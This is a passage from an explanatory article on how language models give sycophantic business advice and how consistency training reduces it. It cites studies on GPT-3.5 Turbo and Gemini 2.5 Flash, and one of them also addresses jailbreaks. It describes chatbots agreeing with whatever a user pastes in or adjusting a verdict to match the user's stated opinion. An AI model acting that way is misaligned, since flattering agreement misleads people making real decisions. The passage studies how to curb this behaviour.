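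This matters to the company head if she hires a consultant who profits from automation and tells him she will run his report past a chatbot. The chatbot is cheap, but whether it keeps him honest depends on whether he thinks it can catch him. If he expects it to agree with whatever she pastes in, he may feel free to exaggerate. It's much less clear that a chatbot would itself give worse advice if she said she planned to ask another, because it has no voucher to earn. We would need to test this before assuming that it would behave like the alumni in the experiment.

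### Training models to ignore the hint

Developers can also try to make a model give the same answer however the user words the question. In consistency training, they ask the model a neutral question and save its answer. They then add something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's opinion, and train the model to still give the saved answer. Nobody has to know the correct answer, which makes the method attractive for questions such as whether a company should hand over its hiring.

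Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tested consistency training on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Training against one kind of misleading hint reduced that hint's influence by 86 per cent on tasks that the training hadn't included. It also reduced the influence of other kinds of hint by an average of 37 per cent. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that similar methods made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic. Both papers relied largely on questions with known answers, so it is uncertain how much the training would help with open-ended business advice.

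A model trained this way should give the company head much the same verdict whether she writes "Should we do this?" or "I think we should do this. Do you agree?" It must still respond to real information, though. Training it to ignore the manager's check on large purchases would make it a worse advisor.

Making a model's answers more consistent can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a model approves a plan in half of its answers because the arguments are finely balanced. Training could make it always approve or always reject the plan, but either result would be more misleading than the mixed answers. A better target would be for every answer, however the question is worded, to describe the decision as close and explain what it depends on.

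This training can't help with the how-to question, because that question actually asks for something different. Broader answers, like those Leung and Urminsky tested, would help more. If the company head left the vendor's failures out of every version of her question, a perfectly consistent model would give her the same badly informed answer each time.
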